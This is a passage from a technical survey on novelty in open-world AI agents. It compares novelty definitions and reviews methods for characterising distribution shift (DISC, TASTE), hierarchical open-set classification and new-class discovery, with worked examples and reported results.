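Boult and colleagues object to any generative theory of novelty, meaning one that defines novelty by a procedure for producing it. Once designers have defined a set of worlds and states and an enumerable set of transformations between them, everything those transformations can produce belongs to a closed world. An open world, by definition, can contain things they can't produce. Boult and colleagues' own definitions only provide a test for novelty. They compare these definitions to the equation $f(x, y) = 0$, which defines a curve whether or not anyone has a procedure for drawing it.

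T-SAL is a generative theory. Molineaux and colleagues claim that their definitions completely describe a space of transformations, and that the framework can generate infinitely many novelties without experts designing each one. Designers can combine any number of edits in sequence, and the edits can introduce new types.

But an infinite set can still leave things out. Molineaux and colleagues give the example of a robot losing its GPS signal, which T-SAL cannot express because it has no way to describe which parts of the world an agent can observe. Boult and colleagues' framework can, because its perceptual operator between the world and the agent can change over time. Boult and colleagues are right that a fixed set of edits is incomplete, but they concede that a generative model can be consistent with their own definition, so their argument doesn't rule out using one.

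Molineaux and colleagues object that definitions relative to an agent prevent fair comparisons, though they do not directly address the criticism of incompleteness. Suppose one agent has practised CartPole with wind and another has not. Wind is novel only to the second agent, so if the first balances the pole for longer, the result does not show which of them handles novelty better. Under Molineaux and colleagues' definition, the novelty is the difference between the calm environment and the windy one, which is the same for both agents.

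Evaluators can reduce this problem by controlling what agents learn beforehand. In SAIL-ON, agents trained on ordinary instances of each domain before a trial. This made their experience more alike, but not identical, as Molineaux and colleagues require for a true comparison. Their own definition ignores experience, so evaluators using it cannot tell that wind was no test for the agent that had practised in it. Molineaux and colleagues accept that agent-relative definitions are better for judging how prepared an agent is.

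T-SAL and Boult and colleagues' definitions mostly serve different purposes. An evaluator could use T-SAL to record what changed and the definitions to work out whether the change was new to each agent.

### What the schemes are good for

The SAIL-ON hierarchy is most useful to test designers. *NovPhy* (2023), a physical reasoning test bed based on an Angry Birds simulator, explains that categories help designers cover a large range of novelties and find the kinds that an agent can't handle. Overlap between categories does little harm here, because a novelty such as a mobile launcher is still in the test whether the designer files it under actions or interactions.

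The hierarchy is less useful to the agent because it sorts changes by where they occur in the world, and changes in the same category can require opposite responses. For example, "interaction novelty" covers a rule change that means the capturing piece is lost too, and would also cover one that gives the capturing player an extra turn. An agent would have reason to capture less often after the first change and more often after the second. This may help to explain why describing novelties by the hierarchy did not significantly improve adaptation in SAIL-ON's final phase.

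A T-SAL edit contains the information that the category leaves out. "Capturing a piece has the added effect of removing the capturing piece" is a change to a domain model, and a planner could compute new moves from it. An agent might therefore do better to describe the edit first and derive the category only if asked. However, Molineaux and colleagues did not make ease of planning a main goal of T-SAL, and the language includes features that existing planners may not support.

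*NovGrid* (2022), a grid world for testing how agents respond to novelty, has a scheme that comes closer to what an agent needs to decide. It separates changes to objects from changes to actions, and changes within one entity from changes to relationships between several. It then classifies a novelty by how it alters the solutions to a task. A barrier novelty makes the best solutions longer, as when a door that used to be open needs a key, while a delta novelty leaves them unchanged.

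In these terms, turning both Boardwalk and Park Place lime green resembles a delta novelty, because the old way of playing still works. An agent that knew this could carry on as before. But to classify the novelty, the agent has to know how the best solutions have changed, so it may need to solve the altered task first.

### Adding new categories

An agent that could extend its own scheme would be less restricted by what its designers anticipated, but it would first have to notice that no existing category fits. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* addresses a formal version of this problem, in which a predictor detects that its set of hypotheses is misspecified. An agent that treated its categories as hypotheses might be able to detect that none of them fits, but detecting this would not supply the missing category.

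T-SAL partly solves this problem because its edits can add new types and properties. Langley's underwater vehicle could describe the unfamiliar kelp as a new type of object and add an event in which the kelp fouls the propellers. The vehicle could not describe the distorted sonar reflections as a change in what it perceives, because none of the edits apply to observation. An agent can therefore use T-SAL to invent new entries in its domain model, but people would have to extend the language before the agent could describe a new kind of change.

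A category that an agent invents must also make sense to others. The teams that ran the SAIL-ON domains, for example, could not have used an agent's own label without an explanation. The agent could explain its label by listing the edits or observations it had grouped under it. Neither the hierarchy nor T-SAL includes a procedure for this. Researchers revised the SAIL-ON categories in a weekly working group.

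Agents that learn their own description of the environment make agreement harder still. Molineaux and colleagues point out that such a description may differ from a person's even when both fit the same observations. The agent and the person could then put the same change in different categories without either contradicting those observations.

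## Identifying the kind of shift in sensory input

The category schemes describe changes in the world, but an agent often has only an unusual image to work from. It has to tell whether the image shows something new (semantic shift) or something familiar that looks different (covariate shift). A self-driving car's novelty detector could give the same score to a pedestrian in fog and a kangaroo in clear daylight, though only the pedestrian belongs to a class the car was trained to recognise.

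Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass. The classifier should still label a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background "dog", but it should reject a picture of a fox, even though the fox may look much like the dogs in the training photographs. A score for how unusual a picture looks could easily be higher for the dog in the raincoat than for the fox. Any threshold that rejected the fox would then reject the dog as well.

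The survey defines semantic shift as any change in $P(Y|X)$, the probability of each label given the input. This includes familiar inputs whose correct label has changed, as well as new classes.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) includes a case that doesn't fit neatly as either a new class or a change in viewing conditions: a vehicle with a large bullbar or a trailer that was rare in training. The car should still treat it as a vehicle, since the class is known. But cleaning the image would not help, because the change is in the object and not in the camera or the weather.

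Different fields of research address the two kinds of shift. Li and colleagues explain that domain adaptation and domain generalisation help a model keep using its existing classes when conditions change, while OOD detection mostly looks for new classes. The kind of shift therefore also determines which methods are worth trying.

Measuring the input in several places can reveal more about a shift than a single score. Jaziri and colleagues point out that an adversarial image, one with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, is almost identical to the original pixel by pixel but produces very different activity inside the classifier. A few black pixels are obvious in the image but barely affect the internal activity. Measuring both the pixels and the internal activity can tell these two changes apart, whereas either measurement alone would miss one of them.

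### Statistics from a diffusion trajectory

Jaziri and colleagues built DISC (Diffusion-based Statistical Characterization) on this idea. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from images like those in its training set. DISC adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to a new image $x$ to get a noisy version $x_\sigma$. The model then returns $D_\sigma(x_\sigma)$, its estimate of the clean image. DISC repeats this at many noise levels, and the resulting series of noisy and restored images is called the diffusion trajectory.

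A little noise hides only fine detail, while heavy noise also hides the overall shape, which the model then has to rebuild from what it learned in training. A shift in texture and a shift in shape can therefore show up at different points of the trajectory.

At each noise level, DISC computes a set of statistics

$$\phi_\sigma^{(m)}(x) = d^{(m)}\big(x_\sigma, D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big),$$

where each $d^{(m)}$ measures a different discrepancy between the noisy image and the restored one. For images, the statistics are:

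- mean squared error, which compares the images pixel by pixel
- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and texture in small patches
- LPIPS, which compares features that another neural network extracts
- local complexity, which measures how stable a network's internal representation is when the input changes slightly
- differences between histograms of texture patterns and of wavelet coefficients, which capture fine detail at different scales.

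Computing $M$ statistics at each of $N$ noise levels turns each image into a list of $N \times M$ numbers. The researchers used 20 noise levels for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The researchers used two methods to identify the type of shift from the lists. The first, k-means clustering, grouped the lists without labels, though the researchers fixed the number of groups in advance and used the true labels to match groups to types. The second was a small neural network trained on labelled examples of each type. The types for CIFAR-10 were adversarial images, mirrored images, images with a black patch, butterflies and handwritten digits. For ImageNet they were two sets of difficult natural photographs, a set of corrupted photographs, CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits.

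The table shows how often each approach identified the right type. With five equally common types, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Evidence used | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, trained network | ImageNet, clustering | ImageNet, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score (Mahalanobis distance from known classes) | 49% | 50% | 19% | 19% |
| Ten detectors' scores together | 49% | 71% | 23% | 34% |
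| Diffusion trajectory, squared error only | 40% | 38% | 33% | 39% |
| DISC | 51% | 71% | 48% | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, the trained network did as well with ten ordinary scores as with DISC, so the advantage there comes from having several numbers, and the diffusion model adds almost nothing. On ImageNet, the network was nearly twice as accurate with DISC as with the ten scores together.

The extra noise levels also matter less than the extra statistics. In a separate ImageNet test, the trained network reached 60.6% with the full trajectory and 56.8% with the best single noise level. Across the trajectory, SSIM alone gave 50.3%, while all the statistics together gave 62.0%. These small differences are uncertain because another table in the paper gives 72.1% for what appears to be the same full method.

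Jaziri and colleagues designed DISC to recognise each corruption or dataset separately, and did not test how well it separates covariate shift as a whole from semantic shift. They argue that the finer distinction is more useful, since one covariate shift may require noise removal and another retraining. But the network could recognise a dataset without detecting that its classes are new. Handwritten digits, for example, differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in style as well as content, so the network could identify them by their plain backgrounds.

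An agent would also use DISC's description only after detecting a shift, and DISC detected some shifts much better than others. Detection is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. With ImageNet as the familiar data, DISC scored 0.989 for digits and 0.939 for butterflies, but only 0.557 for corrupted photographs. It scored 0.507 for mirrored photographs, as expected, because a mirrored photograph of a dog still looks like an ordinary photograph of a dog. An agent that relied on DISC for detection would miss many corrupted photographs and so would not describe them.

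DISC is also slower than a detector that needs only one pass through a classifier, because it runs the denoiser at every noise level. The researchers compare the computation it needs to that of an ensemble of models.

### Shifts that affect the model

DISC's statistics do not depend on the classifier that uses the image, but the same shift may ruin one classifier's answers without affecting another's. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) measures how closely a shift aligns with a model's sensitivity, the direction in which small changes to the input most affect the output.

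Let $p$ be the distribution of the training inputs and $f(x)$ the model's output for input $x$, such as the probability it gives to its chosen class. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the model's sensitivity. A second gradient, $\nabla \log p(x)$, points towards more typical inputs, and a diffusion model can estimate it. TASTE combines them in a quantity called a Langevin Stein operator:

$$\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x),$$

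where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$. Under mild conditions, this quantity averages zero over the training distribution. If the inputs now come from a different distribution $q$, the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{L}_p f(X)] = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\nabla f(X) \cdot \nabla \log \frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\right].$$

The last gradient points towards inputs that have become relatively more common. If it is at right angles to the model's sensitivity everywhere, the average stays at zero, however large the shift. In this sense, TASTE projects the shift onto the sensitivity.

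The simplest experiment has two input variables, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero during training. The task is to predict $x_2 - x_1$. For a model that has learned this perfectly, $\nabla f = (-1, 1)$ and $\Delta f = 0$. Since $\nabla \log p(x) = -x$, the operator reduces to $x_1 - x_2$.

Kozyra and Reinert moved the test inputs 10 units in different directions. A move along $(1, 1)$ puts their centre at about $(7.1, 7.1)$, and the average is zero. This shift is harmless because adding the same amount to both variables does not change their difference. A move along $(1, -1)$ puts the centre at $(7.1, -7.1)$, and the average is about 14.1. The actual model was a small neural network, and its prediction error was largest in the directions where the TASTE value was largest. A score based only on how likely the inputs were under $p$ hardly changed with direction.

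The next test used handwritten digits and a classifier that tolerates changes in a digit's position but not in its angle. Moving the digits did not change accuracy or the average TASTE value. Rotating them lowered accuracy and raised the TASTE value, while scores based on likelihood did not separate the two changes. In this test, TASTE distinguished a harmless covariate shift from a harmful one without any examples of either.

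TASTE can also split the value for one input $x$ into a contribution from each coordinate:

$$r_i(x) = \partial_{ii} f(x) + \partial_i \log p(x)\, \partial_i f(x).$$

For an image, $i$ is a pixel, so the contributions form a map. In practice, the estimate of $\nabla \log p$ is imperfect, and TASTE subtracts the average contribution on familiar data. In the two-variable example, the contributions are $x_1$ and $-x_2$. After the harmless shift, they average 7.1 and −7.1, which cancel in the total but would both stand out on a map. A pixel can therefore be highlighted even when the change doesn't affect the output.

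Kozyra and Reinert tested the maps on photographs of manufactured products and materials with defects marked pixel by pixel. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model had been trained on these photographs. The maps located defects in textures fairly well, with a pixel-level AUROC of 0.868, but the AUROC for objects was only 0.612. Such a map can show an inspector which part of a carpet may be defective, but not whether the defect is a stain or a cut.

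As a detector for single images, TASTE did best relative to other methods on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, it had the highest overall AUROC of ten methods, 0.630 against 0.608 for the next best. It did slightly worse than the best alternatives on corrupted images, and clearly worse on standard sets of unfamiliar pictures such as house numbers and textures. On those sets, its AUROC was 0.765, compared with 0.852 for a simple score from the classifier's outputs, but TASTE made fewer errors at one commonly used threshold.

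With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the second derivatives took too much computation to estimate, so the researchers dropped them. Using only the predicted class, TASTE reached an overall AUROC of 0.722, below the 0.761 of Mahalanobis distance. A version that adds up the most extreme responses across all the classes reached 0.799. The overall figures are consistent with giving adversarial images twice the weight of unfamiliar pictures. With equal weights, that version's lead over Mahalanobis distance would shrink from about 0.04 to 0.01.

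TASTE's weakness on unfamiliar pictures may come from its design. If a classifier confidently mistakes a kangaroo for a dog, small changes to the picture may hardly affect its output. The sensitivity and the TASTE value are then both close to zero. TASTE can help identify changes that disturb the model's output, but a low value does not mean the output is correct.

### Comparison with known examples

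An agent can also describe an odd input by showing which familiar examples it resembles. The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* does this with the same counterfactuals that it uses to compute its score. For each class other than the predicted one, the detector finds a nearby representation that the classifier would assign to that class, and measures how far away it is. The score is

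$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{y \neq \hat{y}} \frac{\lVert CF(z,y) - z \rVert}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert},$$

where $z$ is the classifier's internal representation of the input, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $C$ is the number of classes and $\mu$ is the average representation in training. $CF(z,y)$ is the counterfactual for class $y$. A low score counts as evidence of novelty, because unfamiliar inputs tend to lie near the boundaries between classes.

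In the simplest version, each counterfactual is the closest training example from the other class. The system can therefore show a person the original images, with the nearest examples of the predicted class beside the nearest examples of every other class.

A classifier trained on the digits 0 to 5 classified an "8" as a "3". The nearest 3s in its internal representation did not look much like the input, and neither did the nearest 2s, which were even closer. From these mismatches, a person can conclude that the digit belongs to a class the classifier has never learned.

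They then tried an oddly written "5", which the classifier read as a "0". The nearest 0s looked quite different from the input, but the nearest examples from other classes were 5s that matched it. The input belonged to a known class, so the right response is to correct the label and perhaps add the image to the training data, rather than create a new class.

In both cases, the input lies closer to another class than to the predicted one. A person can tell the cases apart by seeing the resemblance to the 5s and the lack of resemblance to the 2s. An agent working alone would need a further test, such as checking whether the distance to the nearest 5s is normal for two examples of the same digit. The paper does not provide one, and its stated limitations are that it shows only individual cases and does not test the explanations on users.

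The explanations also depend on the detector flagging the input. In the digit experiment, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar digits also accepted 44% of unfamiliar ones. Detection was much better on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the AUROC was 0.971, compared with 0.829 for the best of eight other methods. Computing the score took about 9 milliseconds per image with all 100 classes and about half that with 50.

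### Mixed and unlisted shifts

An image of a kangaroo in fog can show a new class and also be degraded. Under Tamang and colleagues' definition, this is semantic shift because $P(Y|X)$ has changed, but the term "semantic shift" doesn't record the fog. An agent learning what kangaroos look like needs to know about the fog, or it may learn that they are grey and blurred.

None of the three methods was tested on combinations that varied the two shifts separately. DISC's trained network assigns each image to one type, so it could report either the fog or the unfamiliar kangaroo, but not both. A network could instead give separate answers for image quality and class. An agent could also remove the fog, then check whether the object is still unfamiliar, but a cleaning program trained on images of known classes might make the kangaroo look like one of them.

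A shift classifier cannot identify a shift that is missing from its reference set, so it relies on the closed-world assumption that novelty detection was supposed to avoid. If DISC's network has learned to recognise only adversarial images, black patches and digits, it will classify rain as one of those three. Clustering does not solve this, because the researchers set the number of groups beforehand.

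The obvious remedy is to let the agent reject shifts that lie far from all the known types. It could store their statistics and look for groups among them later, much as it might form new classes from unfamiliar objects. Jaziri and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only for shifts that affect the chosen statistics. They recommend choosing statistics that suit the shifts that matter most in each application.

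TASTE and comparison with known examples don't need a list of shifts, so they can respond to rain without having encountered it. But they produce a map or a set of similar pictures, which someone has to interpret. Producing a verbal description would require a further step.

### One input or a whole stream

Covariate and semantic shift are changes in distributions, not properties of single pictures. One dark photograph may be an unusual example from the training distribution, but a thousand in a row are much stronger evidence that the camera or the lighting has changed.

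Averaging over many images can make a small shift in TASTE's values detectable. Suppose these values average zero on familiar images, with a standard deviation of 1, and fog raises the average to 0.2. A value of 0.2 for one image is well within normal variation, but an average of 0.2 over 400 independent images is four standard errors above zero, which is hard to explain by chance. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so it would take more than 400 of them to provide equally strong evidence.

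The experiments with two variables and with rotated digits averaged over whole test sets, which helps explain why their results look cleaner than those for single CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Kozyra and Reinert caution that their guarantees for whole distributions do not ensure reliable detection of individual inputs.

Averages can also hide changes in the input. One kangaroo in 400 frames would barely affect the average, and opposite shifts can cancel out. In the two-variable example, if half the inputs move to $(7.1, -7.1)$ and half to $(-7.1, 7.1)$, the average TASTE value is zero even though every input has moved in a direction the model is sensitive to. An agent therefore needs to keep the individual values as well as the average.

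Timing also helps identify the shift. Fog usually affects every object in view for minutes, while a kangaroo occupies part of the picture and moves across it. An agent could also take a majority vote of DISC's answers over many frames to reduce random errors. But if the network consistently mistakes rain for a black patch, more frames will make the agent more confident in the wrong description.

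## Relating unknown objects to known classes and forming new ones

Suppose a self-driving car has detected that the animal ahead belongs to a new class and is not a familiar animal in fog. The car has never learned the class "kangaroo", but it can still put the animal in a known broad class ("an animal, species unknown") or list some of its properties ("furry, as tall as a person, moving left"). It can do either at the first encounter. After many encounters, it can also group its pictures of kangaroos into a new class.

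### Stopping at a known ancestor

An open-set classifier puts an unfamiliar breed of cat and an unfamiliar aircraft in the same reject class. Hierarchical classification keeps them apart by using a tree of classes. The classes from training are the leaves, and broader classes such as "cat" and "animal" are their ancestors. The classifier should label a new object with the most specific class in the tree that includes it. If the leaves are breeds of cat and dog, the label for an unknown breed of cat should be "cat", and the label for a pika, a small relative of the rabbit, should be "animal".

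Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, took their trees from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They developed two methods. The top-down method starts at the root, where a small classifier chooses among the branches, and repeats this at each ancestor on the way down. In training, each classifier learns to give equal probabilities to all its branches when an image belongs to none of them. At an ancestor $s$ with $K$ branches, the system therefore measures how far the probabilities $p_k$ are from equal:

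$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p_k}$$

If $D$ reaches a threshold $\lambda_s$, the system moves to the most probable branch. Otherwise it stops and reports a new kind of $s$. With two branches, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give $D = 0.51$, while 0.55 and 0.45 give only 0.005. Errors accumulate from one classifier to the next. If each of five classifiers in a row is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, an object reaches the correct leaf only 59% of the time.

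The second method replaces the chain of decisions with a single classifier, which chooses among the leaves and an imaginary "new" class added under every ancestor. There are no training images of "new cat", so Lee and colleagues create them by temporarily removing classes from the tree. When they remove "Persian cat", pictures of Persian cats become examples of "new cat", and when they also remove "cat", the same pictures become examples of "new animal". The best results came from using the top-down classifiers' probabilities as input to this second method.

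A system that stops early more often will be right about more new objects but wrong about more familiar ones, so Lee and colleagues compared methods at the point where each got 50% of familiar images right. The combined method then found the correct ancestor for 53.6% of images from 10 new animal classes and 43.3% from 50 new bird species. On ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes and about 16,000 new ones, it was right for 18.8% of new images, compared with 10.9% for an older method adapted to the task. The ImageNet hierarchy has 396 possible stopping points, while the animal tree has 21. These figures count only exact matches, so a label that is true but too general, such as "animal" for a new breed of dog, counts as an error.

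### A probability for every level

*ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) replaced the thresholds with a probability for every class in the tree, including the ancestors. It trained a separate network for each level. A network that tells cats from dogs may rely on ear and tail shape, while one that separates breeds may rely on fur patterns. For an unfamiliar breed, the first network should make a confident prediction and the second an uncertain one.

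The probability of an answer is the product of the steps that lead to it. For example,

$$p(\text{new cat} \mid x) = p(\text{cat} \mid x)\; p(\text{new} \mid \text{cat}, x).$$

No training data exist for the last factor, so ProHOC estimates it from the breed network's uncertainty. Let $P$ be the total probability this network gives to the known breeds of cat, and $H$ the entropy among them, which is high when several breeds seem equally likely. Then

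$$s = H + 1 - P, \qquad p(\text{new} \mid \text{cat}, x) = \frac{s}{s + P}.$$

Suppose there are two known breeds of cat. If the network gives each of them 0.4 and the remaining 0.2 to dogs, the probability of a new breed is 53%. If it gives 0.95 to one breed, 0.01 to the other and 0.04 to dogs, the probability is 9%.

ProHOC chooses the answer with the smallest expected distance from the truth, counted in steps along the tree, even if another answer is more probable. If the probabilities are 0.4 for Persian, 0.3 for Siamese and 0.3 for a new breed, "Persian" has an expected distance of $0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.9$. "Cat" has an expected distance of 0.7, so ProHOC answers "cat". This answer is ambiguous, because it could mean either a new breed or a known breed that the system can't identify. An agent deciding whether to learn a new class should therefore look at the probability of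 "new" as well as the final answer.

The table compares ProHOC with a classifier that always names a leaf. Accuracy counts exact matches and gives each class equal weight.

| Dataset | Known classes, leaf classifier | Known classes, ProHOC | New classes, ProHOC | Mean distance for new classes, leaf classifier | Mean distance for new classes, ProHOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft types | 84.7% | 78.0% | 22.7% | 2.00 | 1.21 |
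| Plants and animals (iNaturalist19) | 72.4% | 57.7% | 35.6% | 2.23 | 1.10 |
| Simplified ImageNet tree | 79.7% | 62.5% | 30.3% | 2.12 | 1.45 |

An earlier top-down method found the right ancestor for only 8% to 14% of new objects, even though Wallin and colleagues gave it an advantage by tuning its thresholds on the test images. ProHOC is still wrong about most new objects, and it loses 7 to 17 percentage points on familiar ones. But its answers for new objects are, on average, only a little over one step in the hierarchy from the correct one.

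Whether an error of one step in the class hierarchy matters depends on what the agent will do with the label. Wallin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets a penny-farthing. Labelling it a slow-moving vehicle would be enough, because many parts of a driving system treat bicycles, mopeds and electric scooters alike. Calling it a bicycle is one step too specific but may add no regret, whereas calling it just a vehicle is one step too general and may lead the car to expect it to keep up with traffic.

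A system should leave any object that belongs nowhere in the tree at its root. When Wallin and colleagues allowed the aircraft system to do this, it correctly left 78.2% of pictures of office equipment at the root, but its average accuracy on known and new aircraft fell from 50.3% to 47.1%.

### Learning from unlabelled pictures

An agent in use collects many unlabelled pictures, some from known classes and some from new ones. A common way to use them is self-training, in which the system labels the pictures it is confident about and trains on those labels. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, found that self-training does not work well for new classes. When ProHOC predicted a leaf, higher confidence meant higher accuracy, but when it stopped at an ancestor, confidence and accuracy were unrelated. On iNaturalist19, 59% of the predictions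 that stopped at an ancestor were correct or merely too general, and the other 41% were too specific or in the wrong branch.

The SemiHOC system uses vaguer labels. It adds up the probabilities of a broad category and everything beneath it, and assigns that category as the label if the total exceeds 0.95. In the example above, no single answer has a probability over 0.4, but "cat" and everything under it add up to 1, so SemiHOC labels the picture "some kind of cat", which leaves open whether the breed is new.

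Labels also became too specific as training continued, with the model increasingly placing pictures of new classes in the known classes they most resembled. Most correct labels appeared in an early wave and most wrong ones in a later wave, so SemiHOC stops adding pictures to a class after the first wave.

With 20 labelled pictures per class on iNaturalist19, SemiHOC's mean distance from the truth was 0.69 across known and new classes, slightly better than the 0.71 for a system trained on all the labels but no unlabelled pictures. Standard self-training at each level made results worse for new classes, with a mean distance of 1.00, compared with 0.81 for a system that ignored the unlabelled pictures. On the simplified ImageNet tree, SemiHOC did worse than the system trained on all the labels, scoring 1.12 against 1.05 even with 50 labelled pictures per class.

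The new classes in these tests also appeared in the unlabelled training pictures, so the results apply to an agent that has already collected examples of something new. They don't show how well SemiHOC would describe a new thing the first time it saw it. Wallin and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Description by attributes

Placing an object in a class hierarchy gives only the properties that its class shares with related classes. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Describing Objects by their Attributes* that recognition systems should describe objects as well as name them. Their system learns to recognise properties, so it can report that an unfamiliar object is hairy and four-legged. It can also report what is unusual about a familiar object, such as the spots on a dog.

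A system can also use attributes to identify a class it has never seen, if someone supplies a description of that class. For this purpose, *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert and colleagues, 2009) introduced a dataset of over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, with a table showing how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes. A system that has learned "striped" and "hooved" from other animals can recognise a zebra from its row in the table.

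Lee and colleagues tested this approach on a later version of the dataset. Using attributes alone, a system chose correctly among 10 unseen animals 63.9% of the time. Attributes and the class tree worked better together. A score that measures the trade-off between seen and unseen animals rose from 51.3 to 57.5 when Lee and colleagues added information from the tree.

In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) object that most agents in an open world have no attribute detectors, and that it is unrealistic to expect training to cover every property in advance. The objection is strongest against identifying unseen classes, which requires a description of each one. A car can benefit from the description "furry and moving left" without having these class descriptions. But it can only use attributes it has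 learned, so it won't report that an animal is about to jump if it has no attribute for crouching.

Parikh and Grauman (2011) introduced relative attributes, which let a system describe something as furrier than a giraffe. In tests on faces and natural scenes, people could interpret these descriptions more precisely than lists of properties marked present or absent. Comparisons would also suit a self-driving car, since "faster than a pedestrian but slower than a cyclist" is more useful for planning than "moving".

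### Collecting unknowns until they form a group

None of these methods creates a class. If a car meets kangaroos and wombats, a hierarchical classifier may call them all "animal" without ever separating the two. Jafarzadeh and colleagues built a system that forms new classes from a stream of unlabelled pictures. It works in five steps:

1. A detector flags pictures that the classifier is not confident about. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar pictures from a validation set.
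2. Flagged pictures that match no class discovered earlier go into a buffer, where they wait until there are more than 250.
3. A clustering algorithm called Finch groups the pictures by linking nearest neighbours.
4. A quality check looks at each cluster's size and at how widely its members are spread around their average.
5. A manager decides whether to accept a cluster as a new class, hold its pictures in the buffer or ignore them.

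A cluster must contain at least 20 pictures, which keeps the system from creating a class for every odd picture. Widely scattered clusters tend to mix several classes. For instance, a picture of a bird among flowers can link a group of birds to a group of flowers. Jafarzadeh and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on clusters from a validation run to reject those that were too scattered. In their implementation, the system keeps pictures from rejected clusters in the buffer instead of ignoring them.

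Their tests used 1,000 known ImageNet classes and between 5 and 50 unknown ones. Each stream had 5,000 pictures, half of them from unknown classes. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy on known classes with a clustering measure on unknown ones. A picture adds nothing to the score if the system mistakes a known class for an unknown one, or the reverse. The table gives medians for one version of the system.

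| Unknown classes | Pictures of each | No new classes learned | Clusters, no spread check | Strict spread check | Looser spread check | People supply true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Learning without labels closed roughly half or more of the gap between learning nothing and learning with every label. The strict check stopped helping when there were 50 unknown classes, probably because it rejected too many of the few clusters that were large enough. In that test, a version that learned from flagged pictures without this management scored 0.49, higher than any managed version. Waiting for better clusters seems to help only when pictures of each new class keep arriving.

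A real stream would probably contain far fewer novelties. If 1 picture in 100 were novel, 1,000 pictures would include 10 novel and 990 familiar. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar pictures would add about 50 of them to the buffer, so even if it caught every novelty, only about a sixth of the flagged pictures would be novel.

The problem is worse when the novelty is a small part of a busy scene. Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) built *NovelCraft*, a dataset from a modified version of the video game Minecraft in which an agent gathers wood and rubber to make a pogo stick. They placed unfamiliar objects, such as jukeboxes and explosives, in some of the worlds and tested five detectors, weighting the results as if a quarter of the pictures showed something novel. At thresholds that caught 95% of the novel pictures, at most 29% of the flagged pictures were novel. At thresholds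 where 80% of flagged pictures had to be novel, no detector caught more than 3% of the novel pictures. A grouping method for such scenes must therefore handle many familiar pictures as well as new ones.

### Category discovery

Category discovery starts with labelled pictures of known classes and a pool of unlabelled pictures. In novel category discovery, the pool contains only new classes, as if a perfect detector had already removed the known ones. In generalised category discovery, the pool can contain both, so the method must recognise the known classes and group the remaining pictures into new ones.

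The labelled pictures help because the system learns from them which differences matter. Two pictures of an anvil, one from the left and one from the right, may differ in most of their pixels but have the same label. A system that learns to place them close together in its internal representation may also place two views of a jukebox close together, even though it has no label for jukeboxes.

Feeney and colleagues used a method that trains the representation to place two altered copies of the same picture close together, whether or not the picture has a label, and to do the same for labelled pictures of the same class. The method then groups all the pictures with a version of k-means that keeps each labelled picture in the cluster for its class.

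Clusters come without names, so evaluators need a rule for comparing them with the true classes. Clustering accuracy matches clusters to classes one to one, in whichever way makes the most items correct:

$$\text{ACC} = \max_{m} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,m(c_i) = y_i\,]$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $c_i$ is the cluster of item $i$, $y_i$ is its true class, and $m$ is a matching that uses each class at most once. If there are more clusters than classes, the items in unmatched clusters count as wrong.

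A dataset might have 30 items of class A and 20 of class B. If one cluster has 25 As and 5 Bs and the other has 5 As and 15 Bs, the best one-to-one matching of clusters to classes gets 40 of the 50 items right, or 80%. If there are instead three clusters, with 15 As, 15 As and 20 Bs, only one of the two A clusters can be matched to class A, so the accuracy is 70%, even though no cluster mixes the classes.

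B3, the clustering measure that Jafarzadeh and colleagues used, reverses this ranking. For each item, it calculates what share of the item's cluster belongs to the same class (precision) and what share of the item's class is in that cluster (recall). The two mixed clusters average 0.68 on both, so their combined score is also 0.68. The three pure clusters have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.70, for a combined score of 0.82.

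B3 penalises merging classes more than splitting them, which is probably closer to what an agent needs. Jafarzadeh and colleagues warn that their system can't separate two classes once it has merged them. Splitting a class also does harm, since neither half covers the full range of its members, but the agent could later join the halves by giving them the same label. A study that reports only clustering accuracy doesn't show whether a method tends to merge classes or split them.

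### NovelCraft's results

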